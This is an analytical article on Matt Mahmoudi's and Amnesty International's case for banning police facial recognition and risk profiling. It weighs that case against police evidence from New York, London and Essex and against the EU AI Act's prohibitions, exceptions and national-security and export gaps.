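# Matt Mahmoudi on regulating AI: bans, the EU AI Act and rights-based governance

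## Mahmoudi's work and the terms of the debate

Matt Mahmoudi studies how police forces, armies and city governments use artificial intelligence to watch people, and he campaigns for laws that would stop some of those uses. The Centre of Governance and Human Rights' *CGHR Practitioner Series 2026* lists him as an assistant professor in digital humanities at the University of Cambridge. He is also a researcher and adviser on AI and human rights at Amnesty International, as its November 2025 press release, *USA* (2025), confirms. Just Security's undated author page, *Matt Mahmoudi*, also lists him as interim head of Amnesty's Silicon Valley Initiative, a post his Cambridge profiles do not mention. His doctoral research dealt with smart cities and digital border control, and his first book, *Migrants in the Digital Periphery*, came out in 2025.

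Much of his argument about law draws on two investigations he led for Amnesty. One concerned the New York Police Department (NYPD), which used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019. The department refused Amnesty's request for records, so in 2021 thousands of volunteers went through Google Street View images of the city's intersections and marked the cameras they could see. They found more than 25,500, according to Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD’s Surveillance Machine*. Areas where police stopped and frisked more people were also more exposed to cameras that could feed facial recognition. On a sample route to a protest in Washington Square Park, police cameras covered nearly the whole walk. These figures measure exposure to cameras and do not show whose faces the police searched for.

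Evidence of actual searches came later, through a lawsuit that the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, brought on Amnesty International's behalf. In 2022 a judge ordered the NYPD to release more than 2,700 documents. In one case that Amnesty drew from them, police ran facial recognition on two men at the Times Square celebrations on New Year's Eve 2019. The search was based on a report that the men were not dancing and had no women with them, and that one had yelled into his phone in "a Middle Eastern language".

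The other investigation led to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), on the surveillance of Palestinians in Hebron and East Jerusalem. Amnesty's researchers interviewed 21 people there in May and June 2022, surveyed cameras on foot, and drew on testimony that Israeli soldiers gave the veterans' group Breaking the Silence. Witnesses described a system named Red Wolf at army checkpoints in Hebron. A camera photographs each Palestinian who comes through, software compares the face with a database that holds only Palestinians, and the result helps determine whether the person may pass. If the software finds no match, it adds the face to the database. Israeli police run a camera network named Mabat 2000 in East Jerusalem and added facial recognition to it in 2017 and 2018.

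Amnesty could not establish who supplies the software. It chose not to approach Israeli officials during the research because it feared leaks and risks to its staff, and by publication it had received no reply to a letter it sent in April 2023. Its account of Red Wolf therefore relies heavily on people who had passed through the checkpoints or served at them. The Israeli military responded that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

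### The EU AI Act and Amnesty's several voices

In Europe the argument over AI law has centred on the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits the riskiest, including "social scoring", the rating of people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal but carry duties such as documentation and human oversight. Below that level the Act mostly requires openness, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and it leaves minimal-risk software such as spam filters almost unregulated.

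Amnesty's main public voice on this law was Mher Hakobyan, its advocacy adviser on artificial intelligence, rather than Mahmoudi. Hakobyan gave the organisation's sharply critical responses to the provisional deal of December 2023, in Amnesty International's *EU* press release on mass surveillance, and to the Parliament's vote in March 2024, in Amnesty International's *EU* press release on the finished rulebook. Mahmoudi's best-known remark on the Act is much warmer. In a 2023 podcast, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Protecting Society From AI Harms*, he called it "a really good first attempt". But he was speaking before the negotiators had settled the text, and by Hakobyan's account the Parliament gave up an unconditional ban on live facial recognition in those negotiations. Mahmoudi's remark is therefore not a judgement on the law that passed, and Hakobyan's later statements should not be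 attributed to him.

Damini Satija, the other guest on that podcast, joined Amnesty to set up its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija*. The lab investigates the software that governments use to decide who gets housing, benefits and other basic services. Satija has since become a programme director at Amnesty Tech, the division responsible for all this work, and by 2024 Likhita Banerji headed the lab, according to re:publica's *Likhita Banerji*. Mahmoudi's subject is AI-driven surveillance, mainly by police. Their work overlaps, though. Satija also worked on the AI Act and gave the longest explanation of Amnesty's thinking about it on the podcast.

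### Identification, verification and the matter of timing

Facial recognition covers two different operations, verification and identification. Verification checks that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face or an airport gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. Engineers call this one-to-one matching. Identification searches a database to put a name to an unknown face, so it is also called one-to-many matching. When the search happens at a distance and the person takes no part in it, the usual legal term is remote biometric identification ("biometric" because it uses measurements of the body). Amnesty campaigns against identification, and it excluded verification from the scope of *Automated Apartheid*.

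Mahmoudi made the same distinction in a 2023 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Automated Apartheid*, but based it on consent as much as on the number of faces a system compares. A phone's owner knows that it holds an image of their face and has agreed to this. Identification for surveillance, he said, depends on a large database compiled without people's knowledge, by scraping social media or, in Hebron, by having soldiers photograph passers-by. He counted a building that admits people who have registered their faces as a one-to-one system. Strictly speaking, a door that works from the face alone, with no badge or card, performs identification on a small scale, because it has to search through everyone on its list. It differs from Red Wolf in that the people on the list registered themselves. The word "remote" in the legal term marks much the same difference.

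Identification can also be either live or retrospective. Live identification happens as people pass a camera. At a Red Wolf checkpoint, for example, the soldier sees the result while the person is still at the turnstile. Retrospective identification uses stored footage or photographs hours or months later, such as when a shop's camera records a theft and police run a still from the video through a database the next morning.

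The case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York, appears to be another example, which Mahmoudi recounted to MIT Sloan Management Review. Police identified Ingram as a protester with a megaphone, then came to his home without a warrant and stayed for about four hours. Journalists outside noticed that the officers had brought a printed facial recognition report. He was then charged with holding the megaphone too close to an officer's ear.

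Live and retrospective identification use much the same equipment, although legislators often treat live identification as more serious and the AI Act regulates it more strictly. Mahmoudi told Democracy Now! that software can run facial recognition on almost any high-resolution camera from the past ten years, so most cities are "just one software upgrade away" from having it everywhere. Someone deciding whether to join a march cannot know whether or when police will search the footage.

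### The human rights test

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such rights, prohibits only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. UN bodies have made clear that this protection extends to people in public places. Human rights lawyers consider an interference acceptable only if it has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and is proportionate. Amnesty International calls these requirements a three-part test because it counts necessity and proportionality together.

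Suppose 5,000 people are marching through a city. Police suspect two people of setting fire to a building at an earlier march, and want to use a camera to compare every face in the crowd with photographs of those two.

The law comes first. It has to be public, and clear enough that people can tell when the police may do this. It should lay down the grounds for a scan, who authorises and supervises it, how long it may last, and how someone can complain. A general power to prevent crime would probably fall short. The aim is easier, since catching arsonists belongs to the protection of public order. (Finding out who goes to demonstrations would not.)

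The necessity test is whether a less intrusive method would do. If the police know where the suspects live, they can arrest them there, so the scan fails the test. If the suspects have vanished and the march is the only lead, the scan may pass.

That leaves proportionality, which weighs the harm of the measure against what it achieves. Here the software measures the faces of 4,998 people whom nobody suspects of anything. Some people may stay at home because they fear that the police will log their presence. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it also affects the rights to free expression and peaceful assembly. Amnesty points out that people often feel able to protest only because they are anonymous in a crowd.

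Amnesty does not think this last step needs fresh weighing each time, because it holds that scanning people without individual suspicion is indiscriminate mass surveillance, which is never proportionate. On this view, the scan of the march fails however dangerous the two suspects are. A police force would answer that the software can delete each non-matching face within a second, and that the harm to any one marcher is close to nothing. Quick deletion does remove most of the harm if the harm lies in what happens to each person's data, but it changes very little if the harm lies in having to submit to a police check in order to protest at all. The size of the chilling effect also matters, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which Amnesty cites, is more cautious about this than Amnesty. Its position is that surveillance of assemblies can have such an effect in some circumstances.

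Retrospective searches are harder for Amnesty to oppose. When police look up a single face from footage of the fire, they do have individual suspicion of the person in the picture. The objection then has to rest on everyone else in the database, whose photographs the software searches for a match. This is why Mahmoudi strongly emphasizes how such databases are created.

An interference with rights that singles people out by race or religion is discriminatory, and so unlawful whatever its aim. Both of Mahmoudi's investigations focused largely on showing that police and soldiers had used cameras in this way.

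### Code, people and institutions

Mahmoudi said on the MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, "I'm not anti-technology", rejecting a label that people who want to outlaw a technology can expect. He said neo-Luddites are not anti-technology either, referring to a manifesto by the writer Chellis Glendinning that he assigns to his students. He said they worry that technology turns people into numbers and crowds out questions of harm.

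Mahmoudi sees an AI system as "an entire sociotechnical system" that includes the code and the people and institutions that use it. His example was risk-scoring software for child protection, which the political scientist Virginia Eubanks has studied. The software shows a social worker a red signal when a child has been the subject of too many unsolicited reports. Mahmoudi argued that replacing the signal with a paragraph of text would not fix the software, because the problem extends well beyond the code. Satija described a similar case from San Francisco, where a tool meant to help social workers talk with people about their housing needs was used in practice to make yes-or-no decisions. Reading the source code would not have revealed that. Mahmoudi called what is written in the code "somewhat irrelevant" compared with what the system ends up doing in the world.

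Both hosts objected. Shervin Khodabandeh, of the consultancy BCG, asked why part of the remedy could not be technical. Satija agreed that methods for reducing bias exist but said an agency can still use a corrected tool in a discriminatory way. Sam Ransbotham, a Boston College professor whose mother had been a social worker, made what is probably the better objection, that social work is so understaffed that an imperfect tool might still improve on what families get now. Mahmoudi answered that in one programme Eubanks examined, the state spent more on propping up a failed technology than it would have spent on hiring more social workers. That is a fair reply about that programme, though he gave no figures and did not address what to do where the software is cheap and works tolerably well.

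His view is also slightly at odds with his position on facial recognition. If a system's effects matter and its code hardly does, one would expect him to judge facial recognition use by use, and on the podcast he did ask governments to test AI systems for their effects on human rights before considering any rollout. Yet he told Democracy Now! that one-to-many systems are incompatible with the right to privacy "by design". The two statements are consistent only if "design" includes the database, so that collecting millions of faces without consent harms people before any officer runs a search. That reading clearly applies to a database of scraped photographs, but less obviously to a police search against a short list of suspects compiled under a court's supervision.

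## Why Mahmoudi and Amnesty call for bans, not safeguards

In June 2020, as Black Lives Matter protests spread across the United States, Amnesty International called for a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance by police and other state agencies. The ban would stop police from using such systems and companies from developing, producing, selling or exporting them. In Amnesty International's *NYPD ordered to hand over documents detailing surveillance of protests* (2022), Mahmoudi described such a ban as "a much-needed first step" towards dismantling racist policing in New York.

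The wording has since changed in ways that affect what would become illegal. By November 2025, Amnesty International (2025) wanted to prohibit facial recognition "for identification and mass surveillance" by government agencies. "Identification" covers a detective looking up a single face, which the 2020 wording arguably did not. In its August 2026 recommendations to Argentina, Amnesty International (2026) also asked for a ban on unlawful use of remote biometric recognition by "all public and private actors". This would extend the ban to companies, though "unlawful" leaves room for dispute about which private uses would be banned.

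Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes beyond facial recognition to risk profiling, which means estimating how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule and choosing whom to investigate on that basis. Amnesty wants states to ban it in policing, migration and social security, even where an official makes the final decision. The ban would cover scores for places as well as people, and hand-written rules as well as machine learning. It would not cover a tax office noticing that an employer and an employee have reported different wages, or the description of a suspect, since the police already suspect a particular person. In other fields, such as finance, Amnesty accepts profiling with safeguards like independent impact assessments and public registers, but wants organisations to stop using a system if they cannot show that it respects human rights.

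A month earlier, Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) had called for a ban on standalone generative AI built with unlawful web scraping. "Standalone" covers chatbots and image generators but not a word processor with an optional writing assistant. Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) defines the scraping as bulk collection of training data through the web. The models Amnesty studied included GPT-3, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. Read literally, the proposed ban would outlaw most of the best-known chatbots.

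The definition treats all bulk scraping as unlawful, whatever the material and whichever country's law applies, but this is the claim that most needs arguing. The exemption is also odd because a word processor's assistant may run on the same model as a chatbot, trained on the same people's posts and photographs. The briefing passages in The Freelance's *Amnesty International denounces ‘AI’ breaches of human rights* are more cautious than the press release, stating that some tools "risk violating privacy laws".

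Likhita Banerji speaks for Amnesty in its announcement on generative AI, and Alexander Laufer, a researcher at its Dutch section, does so in its *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*. Mahmoudi does not speak for Amnesty in either announcement, so the demands are best credited to the organisation, although the complaint about scraping closely resembles his objection to databases of faces.

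### Scanning without suspicion

Amnesty's broadest argument, the one that ruled out scanning the march, does not depend on any officer misusing a camera. Amnesty argues that comparing a whole crowd with a watchlist, the list of people the police are looking for, is indiscriminate, and that indiscriminate surveillance is never proportionate. If both premises are right, safeguards cannot make the scanning proportionate. A warrant or a rule about deleting data may limit what the police do with a scan, but neither gives them grounds to suspect the passers-by.

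The word "never" makes Amnesty's claim hard to defend. Airport staff search every passenger's bag without suspecting anyone, and few people think this always violates their rights. Amnesty therefore has to explain why a face scan is different. It could answer that a camera can work from a distance without being noticed, that it can reveal who someone is, and that people cannot reasonably avoid public streets. But these are differences of degree, and police can reduce some of them, for instance by putting up signs.

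An English court has rejected a challenge to crowd scanning in London. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that the court found the force's policy complies with human rights law and contains "clear, precise and effective safeguards". One national court's ruling does not settle international law, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that no safeguard could make such scanning lawful.

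### What the New York records add

Mahmoudi's own research supports a more practical argument, that police officers have already broken or stretched the rules for these tools and the same forces would operate under any new ones.

Some 7,500 people volunteered for the New York camera survey, Mahmoudi told MIT Sloan Management Review. The survey shows where misuse was possible, and police records that Amnesty and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project won in court show some of what officers did. According to Amnesty International, NYPD officers and the US Marshals Service arranged for a facial recognition company to watch a private Instagram account, in breach of the department's own policy. In April 2020 police ran a search on two singers purely because of what was in their music video. In June they identified a Black Lives Matter protester who had written "cops should die" on social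 media. The department had stopped tracking the accuracy of its facial recognition in 2015, after finding that the error rate was too high, yet it spent more than $5 million on the technology between 2019 and April 2020.

The two groups selected these cases from the released documents and did not count how many searches were improper. The cases therefore prove that misuse happened, but they are weak evidence of how often it happened among the NYPD's thousands of searches.

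Amnesty identifies only the Instagram case as a breach of the department's policy. If the policy allowed a search over a music video, a stricter one that required a serious crime and a judge's approval might have prevented it. The department's decision to stop testing accuracy after a bad result is more damaging to the case for safeguards. Outsiders needed a five-year lawsuit to learn any of this, and they would find it just as hard to check whether officers were obeying a stricter policy.

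### If the software never made a mistake

The NYPD has since updated its policy to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology", according to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026). Mahmoudi thinks greater accuracy could make matters worse, though it would be welcome to critics who mainly object that the software misidentifies Black people.

In the second part of Mahmoudi's podcast interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Shervin Khodabandeh asked whether his position would change if these tools no longer made mistakes in ten or twenty years. "That's terrifying," Mahmoudi replied. He argued that police already direct their attention unequally. More than 90% of the people they stop and frisk are Black or Brown, he said, and most of these stops do not lead to an arrest. In his view, errors currently limit what police can do with facial recognition, and without them police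 could find exactly the person they want, at massive scale. He called this "a digital stop and frisk", in which the police line everyone up virtually without their knowledge or consent.

No accuracy test can refute this argument, which is an advantage over complaints about biased software. But it may justify banning too much. Fingerprints and police radios also make a discriminatory force more effective, and few people would ban them. Facial recognition differs in its scale and in how easily it can be used unnoticed, so Mahmoudi's answer depends on the argument about scanning without suspicion. Accurate software would also spare people like those wrongly matched in Detroit and New Jersey, whom he mentioned himself.

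Essex, a county next to London, partly illustrates his worry. A Cambridge University study published in March 2026 found that the county force's live facial recognition system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than people from other ethnic groups, Computer Weekly reported. A white suspect was therefore more likely to pass unnoticed. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its use of the cameras after the study. Essex Police has since pointed out, in *LFR understanding the results* (2026), that a second study, by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, did not find the difference statistically significant.

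An error-free system would remove the Essex disparity because it would recognise everyone equally well, but it would not change who is on the watchlist. Amnesty's 2020 statement quotes researchers at Georgetown University who found that Black Americans are more likely to be in police face recognition systems.

Mahmoudi also asked what people could do about a government that has lost their support but already owns the technology. Amnesty's report on Argentina, *Sensing the Surveillance State*, is relevant to that question, and he spoke for the organisation when it was published in August 2026. The report draws on interviews with 21 people, including journalists, activists and pensioners, and on scores of procurement documents and replies to freedom of information requests. Amnesty found that President Javier Milei's government had expanded its intelligence powers through executive decrees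 and resolutions. In 2024 and 2025 the government acquired at least US$1.2 million worth of technology, including facial recognition, drones and tools for monitoring social media. Some interviewees were censoring themselves or joining fewer protests because they feared being identified. One pensioner described a drone hovering within six feet of protesters.

The purchases establish what the Argentine state can do, and 21 interviews cannot show how common the fear is. Drones without facial recognition would also frighten people, so a ban on biometric software would address only part of the problem. The decrees matter more for the argument about safeguards, because a new government can repeal its predecessor's restrictions within weeks while the cameras and software remain in place.

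### The police case, and the reply

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) makes the best-documented case for keeping live facial recognition and regulating it. It puts up signs wherever it uses the cameras, and trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. The Met counts more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with over 1,400 people charged or cautioned. In a single year, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and the software produced 12 false alerts, or one for every 250,000 faces, none of which led to an arrest. For the year to September 2025, the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Eight of the ten were for Black people, a worrying share even in so small a sample.

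Independent tests support much of what the police claim about accuracy. The NPL measured correct matches and false alerts in a live facial recognition system made by Corsight. It found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at two of the three settings it examined for fairness, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*.

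The benefits are less certain. In a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, but this comparison cannot separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces for £320,000 and produced one false match and no arrests.

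Campaigners' best British evidence that safeguards fail comes from searches of stored images. The NPL also tested the software that British forces use to search custody photographs, taken when police detain someone. The software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database, according to the official *Summary* (2025) of the test. But at a lower setting it wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

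Officials had known about the bias for over a year. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that police forces had successfully lobbied to overturn a measure against it, complaining that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Nobody had told the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

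Defenders of regulation can cite the same episode. The government commissioned the test that measured the bias, published the results and bought a new algorithm that showed no significant demographic differences at suitable settings. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the regulator has also audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. In November 2026 the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

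These cases show that particular rules failed in particular places, not that no safeguard could work. A police force that had to log every search and let an outside body inspect the logs might do much better. Amnesty's argument from abuse to a ban therefore also depends on the claims that misuse is hard to detect, that its harm is hard to undo, and that the police should have to prove their safeguards work before they use the technology. The New York lawsuit and the bias that officials kept from the regulator are good evidence that misuse is hard to detect.

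Even with those premises, the argument supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban, because the police might eventually provide the proof. Big Brother Watch has asked the Met for a moratorium until Parliament legislates. A permanent ban has to rest on the claim that scanning people without suspicion is wrong in itself, or on Mahmoudi's fear of what an institution would do with a tool that worked perfectly.

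### A missing child, a murder suspect and a border gate

If a six-year-old disappeared at a busy railway station, the police might want to use the cameras there to search for her face. Amnesty's position forbids this because the software would measure the face of everyone in the station. But most of the reasons for distrusting the police matter little here. A match leads to a rescue, and at the Met's reported error rate, scanning 100,000 people would produce less than one false alert. The claim that such a search is "never proportionate" is very hard to defend in this case.

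Amnesty's best reply is probably that the search is possible only if the cameras and software are already in place, and police can then use them for other purposes. That is a serious worry, but a law that allowed live searches only for people in danger would partly address it. The planned British law would cover "limited safeguarding uses" as well as law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

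When a shop's stored footage shows a murder suspect's face, British police can compare the image with about 19 million custody photographs. Police and other agencies run around 25,000 such searches a month. A trained operator and an investigating officer must check any match, and they treat it as a lead, not as evidence. The police already have good reason to suspect the person in the footage. *Automating Suspicion* exempts suspect descriptions from its ban for this reason, but Amnesty's 2025 wording on facial recognition would still prohibit the search.

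The objection about the database remains, since many of the people in those photographs may never have been convicted of anything. A narrower law could meet much of this objection by banning databases scraped from the web and requiring the deletion of photographs of people who were never convicted. The search for the murder suspect would then stay legal.

A border gate that only verifies a traveller's identity falls outside Amnesty's proposed ban. Consent is weaker here than when unlocking a phone, because a traveller may have little choice. If the gate also checked the face against a watchlist, that would be identification, which the ban covers. If border officials scored travellers on their likelihood of overstaying a visa, Amnesty's separate proposed ban on risk profiling would apply.

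### Scoring people for risk

Amnesty's main scientific objection to risk profiling is that a person's risk of committing a crime cannot be observed. A face match, by contrast, has a right answer even if the software misses it, because the two images either show the same person or do not. Because developers cannot observe risk, they train their models on something that authorities do record, using re-arrest, for example, to predict re-offending.

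Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people recently released from prison, and 200 in each commit another crime. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and catch 120 of the 200, but catch only 60 in the other. A model trained on re-arrests will rate people in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they are no more likely to reoffend. Testing the model against new arrest figures will not reveal the mistake, because the same patrols produced those figures. If the police then send more patrols where the risk scores are high, the gap in arrests will grow.

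The Dutch tax authorities similarly used mistakes in applications as a proxy for benefit fraud. Fraud requires intent, which records do not show, so they compared new applications with earlier ones that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Amnesty contrasts this with credit card fraud, where a bank can ring the customer and quickly find out whether a payment was genuine. The Dutch system also used "non-Dutch nationality" as a criterion, which made officials more likely to investigate people from racialised groups.

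Amnesty believes that having a human make the final decision does not solve the problem. By then the score has already singled someone out for investigation, and officials tend to trust a computer's output.

The report draws on 133 peer-reviewed publications from 1965 to 2026 and on conversations with academic experts, including some who are more favourable to prediction. It also cites Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal's 2025 article *On the unknowable limits to prediction* as an example of work that is less firm about what cannot be predicted. Amnesty did not investigate new individual cases for the report.

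Amnesty acknowledges that advocates of risk profiling promise more consistent decisions and better use of scarce staff. These advocates can reply that every alternative has the same measurement problem. A probation officer's judgement also draws on arrest records, and is harder to inspect than a model. They can also choose to predict something measurable. A benefits agency that audits a random sample of claims learns how often claims contain errors, without distortion from past investigations. If it predicts errors only to correct them, it does not need to know whether they were intentional.

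Amnesty would object that some groups would still face more checks than others. The Dutch criteria, for example, fell heavily on single caregivers with low incomes. Amnesty proposes simpler procedures, better help for claimants and random checks, with fraud investigations only where there is concrete evidence against a person. Random checks treat everyone alike, but they will find fewer errors for the same work if the predictions have any value. Amnesty is less consistent about that value than its demand for a ban suggests. It calls the claims of efficiency "debunked" and elsewhere concludes that the effectiveness of risk profiling is "at best, subject to debate". Such doubt is a good reason not to arrest someone or stop their benefits because of a score, but a weaker reason to prohibit a tool that only helps an agency decide which payments to recheck.

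## What the EU AI Act bans and exempts, and Amnesty's objections

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a full ban on live facial recognition in public places. Amnesty International's Mher Hakobyan welcomed a "landmark decision" and said there was "no human rights-compliant way to use remote biometric identification". But he criticised the Parliament for not banning the risk assessment and forecasting systems that states use to keep people from crossing their borders.

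The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The governments wanted fewer limits on police use of AI, including for predictive policing. By November, the Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited live use of remote biometric identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. In December, after 37 hours of talks, it accepted a ban with exceptions for missing people, terrorism and serious crimes, much like those in earlier drafts.

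It is harder to say which governments were responsible. Truthout's *EU’s AI Act Falls Short* reports that France, Germany and Italy tried to water down the bill late in the talks, but this refers to the bill as a whole. The Good Lobby's *State lobbyists roll back AI Act*, which summarises an investigation by the journalism group Investigate Europe, attributes the pressure for the security exemptions largely to France.

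### Live identification by the police

Article 5 of the Act, which lists the prohibited practices, forbids live remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to act against an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in crimes on a fixed list, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. In a recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles), reproduced by Springlex, the lawmakers defended these exceptions as "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations" in which the public interest outweighs the risks.

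The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the three exceptions are optional for member states. Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and a country may allow all, some or none of them.

Even then, police must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system before using it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. They must weigh the harm of not using the system against the consequences for everyone it affects, and they may use it only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for, as the version published by Prighter shows. They also need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding.

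In an emergency, police may start before they have permission. The European Commission's *Recital 35* allows this only in "duly justified situations", and police must then request permission within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, according to the rest of the recital, which DATUREX reproduces. No authority may make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match.

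These rules would permit the search for a six-year-old missing at a railway station, which Amnesty's position forbids. They would probably not permit police to scan a march for two arsonists, because arson is not on the list of crimes, unless prosecutors treated the fire as terrorism or sabotage, or police showed that the pair posed an imminent danger. The Act and Amnesty therefore sometimes forbid the same search, but the Act allows the harm of scanning innocent people to be weighed against the need for the search, whereas Amnesty thinks that harm rules the search out.

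The ban is also narrower than the one Amnesty wanted. It applies only to the use of these systems for law enforcement, so companies may still develop and sell them in the EU, and a shop that scans its customers is subject to data protection law instead. Before the final talks, Amnesty International and more than 155 other organisations had asked for a ban on anyone using live or retrospective facial recognition, including in border areas and around detention facilities. The Act's recitals exclude border control areas from its definition of publicly accessible spaces.

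### Stored footage, crime prediction and emotions

Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act's general ban covers live identification but not retrospective identification. Identification after a short delay still counts as live, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds, but the Act does not specify how long the delay must be before the ban stops applying.

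Article 26 requires police searching stored footage for a suspect to get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. It exempts the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime, so police who want to identify a murder suspect in a shop's footage would need no authorisation under the Act.

Hakobyan and ten campaigners from eight other organisations criticised this in a joint analysis, Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). They argued that retrospective identification is as invasive as live identification and that lawmakers were wrong to think the extra time would reduce the harm. They also objected that suspicion of any crime would be enough, a lower threshold than existing EU data protection law sets. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Article 26 leaves that law in force, so police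 must still meet its threshold.

The EU AI Act bans authorities from estimating, based solely on profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime. The word "solely" matters because authorities may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The ban also covers only predictions about individuals, so it generally doesn't apply to software that scores neighbourhoods. Amnesty's later proposal is not limited to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, or to predictions about individuals.

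Emotion recognition software infers what people feel from their faces, voices or other bodily data. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but lets police and border agencies use it. The lawmakers' reasons for the ban make this difference hard to defend. They cited doubts about whether such software works, especially across cultures, and the imbalance of power between an employer and a worker or a school and a pupil. These reasons apply at least as strongly to asylum interviews, which involve people from many cultures and a much greater imbalance of power.

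The Act also bans using AI to build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras, with no exception for the police. This addresses Mahmoudi's complaint about collecting faces without people's knowledge, but it does not stop police from searching custody photographs.

### National security

Article 2 exempts any AI system that a state or a company develops or uses solely for national security. The campaigners feared that a government could avoid the impact assessment and the checks for discrimination by calling mass biometric surveillance a national security measure. They wanted exemptions decided case by case, in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and argued that a blanket exemption goes against rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

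Governments can answer that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, which the Act's recitals give as a reason for the exemption. Under the recitals, however, if an agency starts using a national security system for ordinary law enforcement or public security, the Act applies to that use. The Good Lobby warns that police could monitor a protest with AI if they had national security concerns, but on this reading they could not do so merely by citing national security.

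The limit is useful only if someone can check a system's actual purpose. The campaigners' best point is that countries lack clear procedures for checking whether the threat is genuine and serious enough. Having a court or supervisor check this would address much of their objection without subjecting intelligence agencies to the whole Act.

### Police and border agencies

Public bodies that use a high-risk system normally have to register it in a public database, along with a summary of their impact assessment. Campaigners had pressed for this requirement because the original plan covered only the companies that supply the systems. But police, migration, asylum and border agencies will register less information, in a section closed to the public.

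The ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which began in February 2023 and includes Amnesty, made this a central complaint in its statement on the Act, *A dangerous precedent*, from the digital rights network EDRi (European Digital Rights). The coalition argued that affected people, civil society groups and journalists would be unable to know where agencies use AI. It also complained that the high-risk list leaves out fingerprint scanners and the forecasting tools states use to predict and stop migration, and that the EU's large migration databases need not comply until 2030. One of these is Eurodac, which holds asylum applicants' fingerprints.

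When the Council announced the December 2023 deal, it defended the special rules for police as necessary to protect sensitive operational information. The Commission and national supervisors can still read the closed section. Protecting operational information is a good reason to hide the details of an investigation or what a fraud detection system looks for, but a weak reason to hide that an agency uses a system at all. London's Metropolitan Police, for example, puts up signs beside its live facial recognition cameras and still makes arrests.

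The joint analysis goes further and concludes that "none of the bans meaningfully apply to the migration context". That is too strong, because border agencies, like police forces, are banned from scraping the internet for faces. But it is accurate about emotion recognition and scoring migrants for risk.

### Exports

The Act bars European companies from selling social scoring systems in the EU, but not from making them for sale only to foreign governments. High-risk systems for export also do not have to meet the Act's standards. In Amnesty International's response to the December deal, Hakobyan called this a "dangerous double standard", because companies could profit abroad from technology that the EU considers too harmful for its own residents.

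The Act's legal basis explains part of the gap. Most of its bans rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Exports come under other laws, including a 2021 regulation that lets governments require licences for surveillance technology likely to be used for repression. But a licence is weaker than a ban, and the EU could ban exports of social scoring systems, as it already does for equipment whose only practical use is torture or execution.

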